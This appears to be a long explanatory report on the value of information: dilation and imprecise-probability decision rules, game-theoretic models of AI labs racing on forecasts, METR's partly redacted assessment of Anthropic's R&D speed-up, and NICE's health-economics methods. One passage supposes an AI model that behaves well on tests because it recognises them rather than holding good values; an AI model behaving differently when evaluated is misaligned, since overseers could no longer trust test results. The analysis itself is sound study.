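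The flat programme avoids being ruled out only because the funder has to pick a single programme. If the funder could choose between fast and slow by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff would be at least 6.2 throughout the range, which beats the flat programme's 6. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, note that maximality and E-admissibility ordinarily agree when the set of probabilities is closed and has no gaps. This example shows that agreement also requires being able to randomise between the options.

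### How an answer can widen the range

Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Q is an unrelated claim you know nothing about, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. An honest assistant offers to tell you, for free, whether "the coin landed heads" and Q have the same truth value.

If q is the probability of Q, the answer "same" has probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is ½q / ½ = q after "same" and 1 − q after "different". Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the probability of heads from exactly ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied its general conditions in a 1993 paper. It can occur only if the set of probabilities allows some connection between the evidence and the event. Someone certain of Q would treat "same" as proof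 of heads, someone certain that Q is false would treat it as proof of tails, and only someone with q = ½ would think it irrelevant.

Suppose you can bet on the coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 1 on tails. Before you hear the answer, the bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, and everyone who thinks the coin is fair should take it. If the answer is "same", the bet is worth 4q − 1, which ranges from −1 to 3. If the answer is "different", it is worth 3 − 4q, which has the same range. The lowest value is −1 either way, so a maximin agent turns the bet down and gets 0. An agent who foresees this would pay any amount up to 1 to avoid hearing the answer.

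Bradley and Steele present the same bet with 10 black and 10 white marbles divided in an unknown way between two urns, where the free information is which urn the marble will come from. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld had given a similar example in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). They also discussed people who value ignorance for its own sake, such as someone who doesn't want to know how a detective novel ends. Good's theorem, that a lone decision-maker never expects to lose from free information, doesn't cover that reader, because knowing the ending spoils the book, so the information isn't really free. The coin example is a more serious problem for the theorem because learning the answer doesn't change any of the payoffs.

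The problem affects more than this one bet. Suppose a person prefers A to B but, contrary to the usual requirement, prefers "B if Z happens, otherwise C" to "A if Z happens, otherwise C". If they first learn whether Z happens, they will take A whenever it does, so learning first gives them the lottery with A. If they choose before learning, they can have the lottery with B, which they prefer, so they would pay not to learn about Z. Bradley and Steele use this argument, which goes back to Seidenfeld's work in the 1980s, to show that maximin's problem comes from the condition that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened.

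An AI forecast could cause dilation if people disagree about which conclusion it supports. Suppose a funder thinks alignment is exactly 50% likely to be hard and commissions a test of whether a model behaves well. The funder has no idea whether good behaviour on the test is a sign of good values or of a model that recognises tests. Either a pass or a fail could then widen the funder's 50% into a range of probabilities. The 80%/30% forecaster from the earlier examples cannot cause dilation, because with those known rates a forecast of "short" raises every probability in the range.

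### Replies to the coin example

A maximin agent who could commit to a plan before the answer arrives would avoid the loss. At that point, "bet whatever the answer" is worth 1 for every value of q, while "bet only after 'same'" is worth between −0.5 and 1.5, so the agent would choose always to bet. But the plan is hard to keep, because the same rule would lead the agent to refuse the bet once the answer is in. Bradley and Steele argue that people should treat their own later choices as facts to predict, as Odysseus does when he has his crew tie him to the mast. An institution may be able to bind itself in a similar way. For example, a funder could sign a grant agreement before commissioning a report, though it would then have to honour the agreement even if the report contained a good reason to cancel.

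Another reply is to change how beliefs respond to evidence. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that people who hold a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant. Someone who ignored the assistant would keep the probability of heads at 1/2, take the bet and expect to gain 1. But they would be wrong to forget the answer, because if they heard "same" and later learned that Q is false, they would know that the coin landed tails. Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good enough reason to abandon the standard method, which updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule.

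Other philosophers think the problem is the range itself. Roger White argues that if you know your probability of heads will be "0 to 1" after either answer, it should be "0 to 1" already, which is absurd for a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two later sets of beliefs only look the same. Each committee member's probability of heads moves in opposite directions after "same" and "different", and the member's two later probabilities still average 1/2.

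Adam Elga's argument against using ranges of probabilities involves two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from −10 to 15, so it seems permissible to refuse both, one after the other. Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid this, but withdrew the claim after other philosophers produced one that does. Bradley and Steele think a rule that merely permits refusing both is acceptable anyway.

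A similar approach to the value of information keeps the range of probabilities and rejects maximin. Its main result is that under maximality, learning for free is always permitted. The proof treats each probability function in the range as a committee member and applies Good's theorem to one member at a time. After each answer, maximality allows whatever that member would choose, so the later decisions might all be the ones that member prefers. If they are, the member expects to do at least as well as by not learning. No member can therefore be sure that refusing the information is better, so maximality never requires refusal.

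Maximality can still permit an agent to pay to avoid information. A committee member who is certain of Q thinks the bet will be worth 3 after "same" and −1 after "different", but does not know whether the committee will take it after either answer. For this member, learning the answer is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does. Paying an amount d to avoid the answer is worth 1 − d, which is not clearly worse than learning until d exceeds 1.5. So maximality allows someone to pay nearly 1.5 to protect a bet worth only 1, which is more than a maximin agent would pay. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible decision rule for probability ranges forbids such payments altogether. Their argument counts more against maximin, which requires the payment, than against using ranges, but a rule this permissive gives a funder little guidance.

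### Calculating a range for the value of information

A funder with a range of probabilities can calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) at each of them and report the lowest and highest results. If p is the probability of short timelines and only the fast and slow programmes are available, the EVPI is 8p when p is below 38.5% and 5(1 − p) when it is above. As p goes from 20% to 60%, the EVPI rises from 1.6 to 3.08 at the threshold and then falls to 2.0, so the funder has to check the threshold as well as the two ends to find the maximum.

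For the 80%/30% forecaster, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is between 0.08 and 1.54 over the same range. If the funder extends the range down to 10%, the lowest EVSI is zero, because neither answer would change the choice at 10%. At a price of 1, buying is worthwhile only for probabilities between 31.6% and 49.0%. Maximality would therefore allow either buying or not buying, provided that each probability in the range is assessed as if the funder would later act on that same probability, updated on the answer.

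A zero in the range is more useful when the funder can identify the conditions that would produce it. In the example with two unknowns, the fast programme is worth 3 more if alignment is easy and 3 less if it is hard. Let j be the probability that timelines are short and alignment is hard. This probability can be anything from 0 to 40%.

| Value of j | Worth of learning alignment difficulty | Worth of learning timelines |
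|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 20% (independent) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 31% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Learning alignment difficulty is worthless when j is about 31% or 32%. Hearing that alignment is hard then lowers the payoff of the fast programme but also makes short timelines more likely, and the two effects offset each other enough that the funder never switches. So before paying for research on alignment difficulty, this funder should ask whether hard alignment and short timelines tend to go together. For any single value of j, learning timelines is worth more than learning alignment difficulty. This ranking is clear only when the two are compared at the same probabilities, because their separate ranges overlap, at 0 to 4.0 for alignment difficulty and 1.8 to 4.2 for timelines.

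Each of these calculations assumes that the decision-maker will base the later choice on a single probability from the set. In the coin example, the assistant's answer is worth nothing to anyone who gives Q a probability between 25% and 75%, and up to 0.5 to people whose probability is closer to 0% or 100%. The range is therefore 0 to 0.5, yet a maximin agent would pay 1 to avoid the answer. Before relying on such a range, a funder needs to decide how it will choose once it has the forecast.

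A very wide range also makes it harder to learn. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 1 for short timelines will still have that range after any number of fallible forecasts, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the range starts at 1% to 99%, one forecast of "short" from the 80%/30% forecaster changes it only to 2.6% to 99.6%. Ten such forecasts, if independent, would raise the bottom of the range above 99%. But AI forecasters read the same papers and watch the same companies, so ten independent opinions would be hard to find.

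Few published analyses of AI risk use decision rules for ranges. Forethought's comparison of timelines comes fairly close, because it reports its two contributors' estimates separately. If every estimate in a set ranks two options the same way, all three rules preserve that ranking. The contributors can therefore agree that a given cut in takeover risk does more good on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, without settling their much larger disagreement about how valuable the future would be.

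### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a set of probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, and analysts have used it mainly for problems such as water supply and climate adaptation. They run a plan through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions and mark the runs in which it misses a stated goal. They then look for a simple description of the conditions those runs share, revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again. Probabilities enter late in the process, when someone has to judge whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

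The funder's problem is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the goal is a payoff of at least 5.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 13 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Slow programme | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The fast programme misses the goal only if timelines are long and alignment is hard. The slow one misses it whenever timelines are short, which is 40% likely. A funder who wants the best chance of reaching the goal therefore needs to know only whether the combination of long timelines and hard alignment is more than 40% likely. Without knowing how the two unknowns are related, the funder can say only that this probability is between 10% and 50%, but that is a much narrower question than when advanced AI will arrive. The funder could also try to improve the plan, perhaps by holding back some money for slower work in case alignment proves hard and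 progress slows.

The answer depends heavily on the goal. If the funder needed a payoff of 8, the fast programme would succeed only if timelines were short and alignment was easy, which has at most a 40% probability. The slow programme would succeed whenever timelines were long, which has a 60% probability. It would therefore be the better choice however the unknowns were related, and no forecast of alignment difficulty could change that. The method also treats payoffs of 1 and 4.9 as the same failure, so the funder can use it to identify an uncertainty worth investigating, but not to decide how much to spend on it.

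## When rivals react to the same forecast

Good's theorem, that free information is never expected to hurt, applies only to a single decision-maker acting alone. If two AI companies read the same forecast, each has to consider how the other will respond to it, and both can end up worse off than if nobody had published it.

### Two labs and one forecast

Suppose two labs are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and each lab must choose between being careful and rushing.

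| | Both careful | One lab rushes alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 6 each | 7 for the rusher, 0 for the careful lab | 2 each |
| AGI is far | 6 each | 4 for the rusher, 5 for the careful lab | 2 each |
| Average | 6 each | 5.5 for the rusher, 2.5 for the careful lab | 2 each |

A lab that knows nothing about timelines has to compare average payoffs. Being careful then has the higher average whatever the other lab does (6 against 5.5 if the rival is careful, 2.5 against 2 if it rushes), so both labs are careful and each gets 6 on average.

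Now suppose someone publishes a perfect forecast. If the forecast is that AGI is far, both labs stay careful and still get 6. If it is that AGI is near, rushing is better whatever the other lab does, so both rush and get 2. Before the forecast comes out, each lab can therefore expect only 4, and the forecast is worth −2 to each of them. Neither lab can protect itself by ignoring the forecast, because a lab that stayed careful when AGI was near would get 0.

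The loss comes entirely from competition between the labs. If one company owned both, it would keep both careful in either state, and the forecast would be worth zero.

Each lab would still pay for the forecast. A lab that buys it secretly can rush when AGI is near, while its rival is still being careful, so it averages (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5 and the rival averages 3. If both labs buy, each gets 4. Buying therefore raises a lab's payoff from 6 to 6.5 if the other lab doesn't buy, and from 3 to 4 if it does. At any price below 0.5, both will buy, and each will lose 2 plus the price compared with neither buying. The buyer's advantage depends on secrecy. If the rival knew about the purchase, it would expect 3 whether it was careful or rushed, and if it rushed, the buyer would get only 3.5.

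A less accurate forecast can do more damage than a perfect one. Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by being careful when the probability that AGI is near is below 60%, and by rushing when it is above 67%. In between, each lab does better by matching its rival. The 80%/30% forecaster from the earlier examples can raise the labs' probability from 50% to 73%, which makes both rush. This happens 55% of the time, so each lab's expected payoff is 3.8, compared with 4 under the perfect forecast. A forecaster too weak to push the probability above 60% would do no harm.

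The result reverses if the labs already think AGI is probably near. At an 80% probability that it is near, both are already rushing, and each gets 2. A perfect public forecast will be "far" 20% of the time, which lets both slow down and raises each lab's expected payoff to 2.8. If p is the probability that AGI is near, publishing a perfect forecast lowers each lab's expected payoff by 4p when the labs would otherwise be careful and raises it by 4(1 − p) when they would otherwise rush. Anyone publishing a timeline forecast would therefore benefit from first knowing how hard the labs are already racing.

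### Private gains without public benefit

The idea that people will pay for information with no social value goes back to Hirshleifer (1971), in "The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity". Economists had mostly worried that too little research gets done because inventors capture too little of the value of their work. Hirshleifer identified an opposing incentive. People can use superior information to gain at others' expense, so they have a reason to acquire it even if it is of no use to society.

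Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge, early knowledge of something that time will reveal anyway, from the discovery of something that would otherwise stay hidden. A trader who learns early that the harvest will fail can buy up grain while it is cheap, but this doesn't create any more grain. Hirshleifer concludes that in an economy where people can only trade, a community should pay nothing for all its members to learn the future at the same moment. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes the passage and objects that this defies common sense and experience. The objection holds if people can do more than trade, since a farmer who hears about a drought in time can plant a different crop.

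A forecast of when AGI will arrive is mostly foreknowledge. A government that uses it to prepare is like the farmer, while a lab that uses it to time a sprint is more like the trader. The forecast does more harm in the two-lab game than in Hirshleifer's economy, because both labs respond in a way that destroys value instead of just moving it from one to the other.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

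Labs also learn about each other from product releases, test scores and leaks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability matters much more for winning than lowering safety does.

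Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, under three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ / (en), so every team chooses that level (or 1, if the formula gives more than 1).
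- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every capability, and what matters is the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its reward would then be about s − Δ, against the (1 − e)s it can expect from letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to 1.

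For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always safest. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that true information can do when it spreads. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the no-information condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. Companies today have years of measurements of their own models, so the relevant comparison is now between private and public information.

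Private information is safer when skill matters a great deal, but public information can be safer when skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, as in the third row. Under private information, a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, whereas under public information, danger arises whenever the two best teams are close in skill, however strong they are. As μ grows, the first situation becomes rare much faster than the second.

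In this model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20. Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to win the prize.

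The no-information condition is again at least as safe as private information. In the paper's main simulation (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is safer than private when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The size of the gap between public and private information depends on the other parameters. If luck plays no part, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49.5% in both conditions at those values of μ and enmity. With μ at 3, the risk is 27% with public information and 13% with private.

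A timeline forecast affects this model mainly through m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states think a race is decisive when they expect quick, predictable progress. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States then greatly increased its spending. A forecast that the route to AGI is short and well understood could have a similar effect, even if it contains no information about any particular lab. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against unfounded hype, but a well-founded forecast of fast progress would also raise the risk in their model.

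Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of secrecy doing harm is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building long after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which counts against this view. An earlier correction might have worked better, before the programme had so much money and political support.

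They give Sputnik as the opposite case. The satellite's public launch in 1957 showed Americans that they were narrowly behind, and the space race followed. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not provoke its rivals into a race. There is only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, so these examples illustrate the model more than they test it.

### Learning how dangerous the technology is

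Information can also reveal a danger that the competitors share. In the two-lab game, suppose that a lab rushing alone when AGI is near gets 5 instead of 7, because it might be harmed by a disaster it causes. After a forecast of "near", a lab with a careful rival would prefer to stay careful. Both labs rushing would still be an equilibrium, but the labs could now avoid it by reassuring each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about real AI development. It denies that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

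Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion with a model from the study of investment timing. The first of two players to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and the first player gets its value, V. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

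first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Each player wants to go first as soon as V exceeds I / π, however large D is. A planner who cared about both players would wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. With I = 1, π = 90% and D = 10, the players deploy once V exceeds about 1.1, and the planner waits until it exceeds about 3.3. Raising D to 100 raises the planner's threshold to about 23.3 but leaves the players' threshold unchanged.

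In this model, research on how bad an AI catastrophe would be is worth nothing to the competitors, though it could be worth a great deal to a government able to control both. Research on alignment difficulty could still affect the race, because a lower π raises the value at which the players deploy.

A larger D makes matters worse when a player thinks it is safer than its rivals. A player that believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned, and its rival's an 85% chance, would also see going first as a way to reduce the risk to everyone. With D = 10, this player would deploy at a value of 0.56 instead of 1.1, and learning that the catastrophe would be larger than it thought would make it deploy even sooner.

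D cancels because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for another year, it would avoid that year's risk, and D would no longer cancel. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. *Against racing to AGI* and Tan therefore disagree largely about whether one lab's restraint would slow the others. Evidence on that question could change a lab's best action even when further evidence about D could not.

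### Learning that a rival has stopped

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both indicated they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how much it would help if each company could see what the other was doing.

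In one model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. As long as either continues, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop arrives slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues. In one example, both stopping is worth 10 and racing forever is worth about 1.2, yet racing forever is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive (treating the model's rates as yearly). Firms that trust each other to be rational can therefore avoid racing forever even if monitoring is quite slow.

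Two rival firms need faster monitoring if each suspects that the other would never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. If it takes between seven months and about 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, each firm does better to stop first, because it expects a willing rival to follow soon.

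More transparency can therefore do harm before it does good. With this example's numbers, that happens only when each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news only helps.

Tan expects monitoring to calm a race in its early stages, since a lab that knows its rival is years behind can take its time over safety. But near the end, a lab that learns its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Tan argues for this "breakout" in words rather than deriving it from the equations, but it fits the earlier finding that public information is most dangerous in close and decisive races. Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the winner's gains, so that coming second is less of a disaster.

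Fear of a rival can drive a race even when there is no rival to monitor. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A reliable report on the German programme could have changed his decision.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

AI companies now have to decide how much of their progress to show outsiders. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure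 nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions from the public version. Anthropic said it aimed the redactions at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

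If the missing material would show rivals how to speed up their research, publishing it could shorten timelines for everyone, so Anthropic's reason for withholding it is serious. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same redactions and could give the same explanation. Readers who can't see the evidence can't tell these motives apart, though METR, which did see it, can judge better.

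The redactions also do nothing about the other hazard in the race models, because every competitor can learn from the headline figure that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before. News like this could make a close rival cut corners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. This shows that the report was informative, but not whether it made any lab race harder.

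Withholding detail can mislead people who are not racing. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. An official whose plans depended on whether the speed-up had reached 2 would have taken the public statement as a reason to wait, even though the private figures showed that the question was almost evenly balanced. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's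 early warning threshold.

Anthropic could have published the more precise estimate without explaining how it had achieved the speed-up. Governments could also ask to see the redacted evidence in confidence, as METR did. They could then use it to decide on safety rules without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors, as long as they kept it secret and did not start racing themselves.

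## How health agencies use the method

A health agency deciding whether to pay for a new drug resembles the lone decision-maker in Good's theorem much more than an AI lab does, because no rival gains by acting on the evidence first. These decisions are part of health technology assessment, the field where value-of-information analysis is best established. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes them for the National Health Service (NHS). NICE (2022) sets out its rules in a manual that it last updated in March 2026. When one of its committees recommends a treatment, NHS bodies normally have three months to start paying for it.

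The committees measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. The committees normally consider a treatment good value if it costs less than £25,000 per extra QALY, and they need a stronger case as the cost rises towards £35,000 and beyond. An analyst can calculate a treatment's net benefit by putting a price on a QALY, converting the treatment's health effects into money, and subtracting its cost.

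### Adopting a treatment and studying it further

Suppose a new treatment gives the average patient an extra 0.02 QALYs and costs £400 more than standard care. At £25,000 per QALY, the extra health is worth £500, so the incremental net benefit is £100 per patient. The evidence is thin, so the analyst models uncertainty about this average as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £400. This implies a 40% chance that standard care is the better choice.

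The 95% interval runs from about −£680 to £880, so a conventional test would find no statistically significant difference. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, rejected such tests as a basis for adopting treatments. The agency has to choose one of the two treatments, and the new one has the higher expected net benefit. Refusing it for lack of significance would cost an expected £100 per patient, or £10 million over 100,000 patients.

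The 40% chance of error matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an account of the work's influence by Claxton's own university, the University of York, treats this change in how agencies understand uncertainty as the work's key contribution.

### From one patient to a population

When two options differ by a normally distributed amount, a short formula gives the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If m is the mean difference, σ its standard deviation and z = |m| / σ,

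EVPI = σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. Statisticians call the part in square brackets the unit normal loss. Here z is 0.25, the unit normal loss is 0.286, and the EVPI is about £115 per patient.

The same answer benefits every patient who faces the choice. For 100,000 patients, perfect information is worth about £11.5 million, which is the most any trial could be worth.

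Analysts usually give less weight to benefits for later patients. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, a British study of care during major surgery, also assumes a normal distribution. It counts the patients expected over five years and discounts at 3.5% a year. If the 100,000 patients in the example arrive evenly over five years, discounting at this rate lowers the total from £11.5 million to £10.7 million. If patients keep arriving at the same rate for ten years, the discounted total is £19.7 million.

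It is hard to know how long a choice will stay relevant, because a cheaper or better treatment may come along. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) is the first of two guides written for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. Fenwick and colleagues observe that published studies tend to use a horizon of one year and then one of 10 to 20 years, with no clear justification, and recommend testing several horizons.

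Real models have many uncertain inputs, and their results rarely follow a bell curve. Analysts therefore draw a random value for every input, run the model, record each treatment's net benefit, and repeat perhaps 10,000 times. Fenwick and colleagues show how to calculate the EVPI from these runs, using an example with five runs and three treatments. Treatment Y has the highest average, 13 QALYs after subtracting costs, but another treatment is better in three of the five runs. Picking the best treatment in each run would give an average of 15, so the EVPI is 2 QALYs per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, valuing a QALY at $50,000, the total is about $47 million after discounting.

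If an analyst leaves an input out of the random draws, the model treats it as known for certain. Fenwick and colleagues warn against doing this with inputs that have little evidence behind them. Those inputs need a wide distribution, which the analyst can get from experts if there are no data.

### Choosing what to study and how large a trial to run

If the population EVPI is less than the cost of research, the agency can end the analysis. Otherwise, the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) helps it decide what to study. Suppose the treatment's cost has a standard deviation of only £50, and the rest of the uncertainty is about its effect on health. Learning the exact cost would be worth 42p per patient, or about £42,000 in total, because it would rarely change the agency's choice. Learning the health effect would be worth £113 per patient. A trial of the treatment's effects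 would therefore be much more useful to the agency than an audit of hospital bills.

The value of a particular trial, called its expected value of sample information (EVSI), depends on the trial's size. Suppose net benefit varies between patients with a standard deviation of £4,000, and a trial costs £1 million to set up plus £5,000 per participant. Half the participants get the new treatment and half get standard care. The table assumes that 100,000 patients will face the choice between the two treatments once the trial has results.

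| Patients per group | EVSI per patient | Total EVSI | Cost of trial | Expected net benefit of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £32 | £3.2m | £1.5m | £1.7m |
| 100 | £51 | £5.1m | £2.0m | £3.1m |
| 250 | £76 | £7.6m | £3.5m | £4.1m |
| 500 | £91 | £9.1m | £6.0m | £3.1m |
| 1,000 | £101 | £10.1m | £11.0m | −£0.9m |

The expected net benefit of sampling is the total EVSI minus the trial's cost, and it is highest at about 250 patients per group. After a trial of that size, the agency would go back to standard care if the new treatment's measured net benefit was more than £80 worse, which has a 37% chance. A trial of 1,000 per group would be more accurate but would cost more than its information is worth.

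Patients who need treatment before the trial ends don't benefit from its results. If the 100,000 patients arrive over five years and the trial takes two, its results can help only 60,000. The best trial size then falls to about 165 patients per group, and the net benefit falls to £1.2 million. Fenwick and colleagues also count the health that participants lose by receiving the treatment that looks worse. That loss is only about £25,000 for a group of 250 here, but in a rare disease the participants may be a large share of all patients.

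These calculations are easy with a normal distribution. For other models, regression methods avoid most of the repeated runs that make nested simulation, the traditional method, slow. The analyst draws perhaps 10,000 sets of inputs, simulates one trial for each, and records the trial's result alongside the model's net benefit for each treatment under the same inputs. A curve fitted to each treatment's points estimates its expected net benefit given any trial result. For each simulated trial, the analyst takes the higher estimate, then averages these and subtracts the expected net benefit of choosing now.

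In the example, with 250 patients per group, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.56. A trial result £100 better than expected would raise the agency's estimate by only £56, because the agency also gives weight to its estimate from before the trial.

### Two pilots in the NHS

Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, tried the method on topics that the NHS's research programme was already considering: screening for age-related macular degeneration (an eye disease), manual therapy for asthma and chronic lung disease, and low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. None met all the original selection criteria, but the team finished each analysis within the programme's normal timetable. Each took about six weeks of a researcher's time, which the team recommended spreading over 10 to 12 weeks.

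In a second pilot, *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) reanalysed six topics for NICE and calculated the population EVPI of each for England and Wales. The values ranged from £2.8 million for liquid-based cytology, a way of preparing cervical screening samples, to £865 million for the use of two anti-clotting drugs, clopidogrel and dipyridamole, in stroke patients. The team concluded that the further research previously recommended on liquid-based cytology should not be a priority, but that research on the stroke drugs should be commissioned.

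These figures depended on how the analysts set up each problem. For the anti-clotting drugs, the figures differed between groups of patients, and the analysts also tested the effect of including medical events that seemed unrelated to the treatment. Claxton and colleagues found that leaving out a competing treatment could greatly change the value of research even when the recommended treatment stayed the same. They thought the hardest work was structuring the decision, combining the evidence and describing the uncertainty, which must all be done before calculating an EVPI.

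### Approving a treatment only in research

An agency can't always decide whether to adopt a treatment separately from whether to study it. Once any doctor can prescribe a drug, patients have little reason to join a trial in which half of them won't get it. Adoption can also require spending that the agency can't recover, such as the purchase of equipment. An agency may therefore do better to restrict a treatment to people who take part in a study, which is called "only in research". The alternative is "approval with research", which makes the treatment available to everyone while the study runs.

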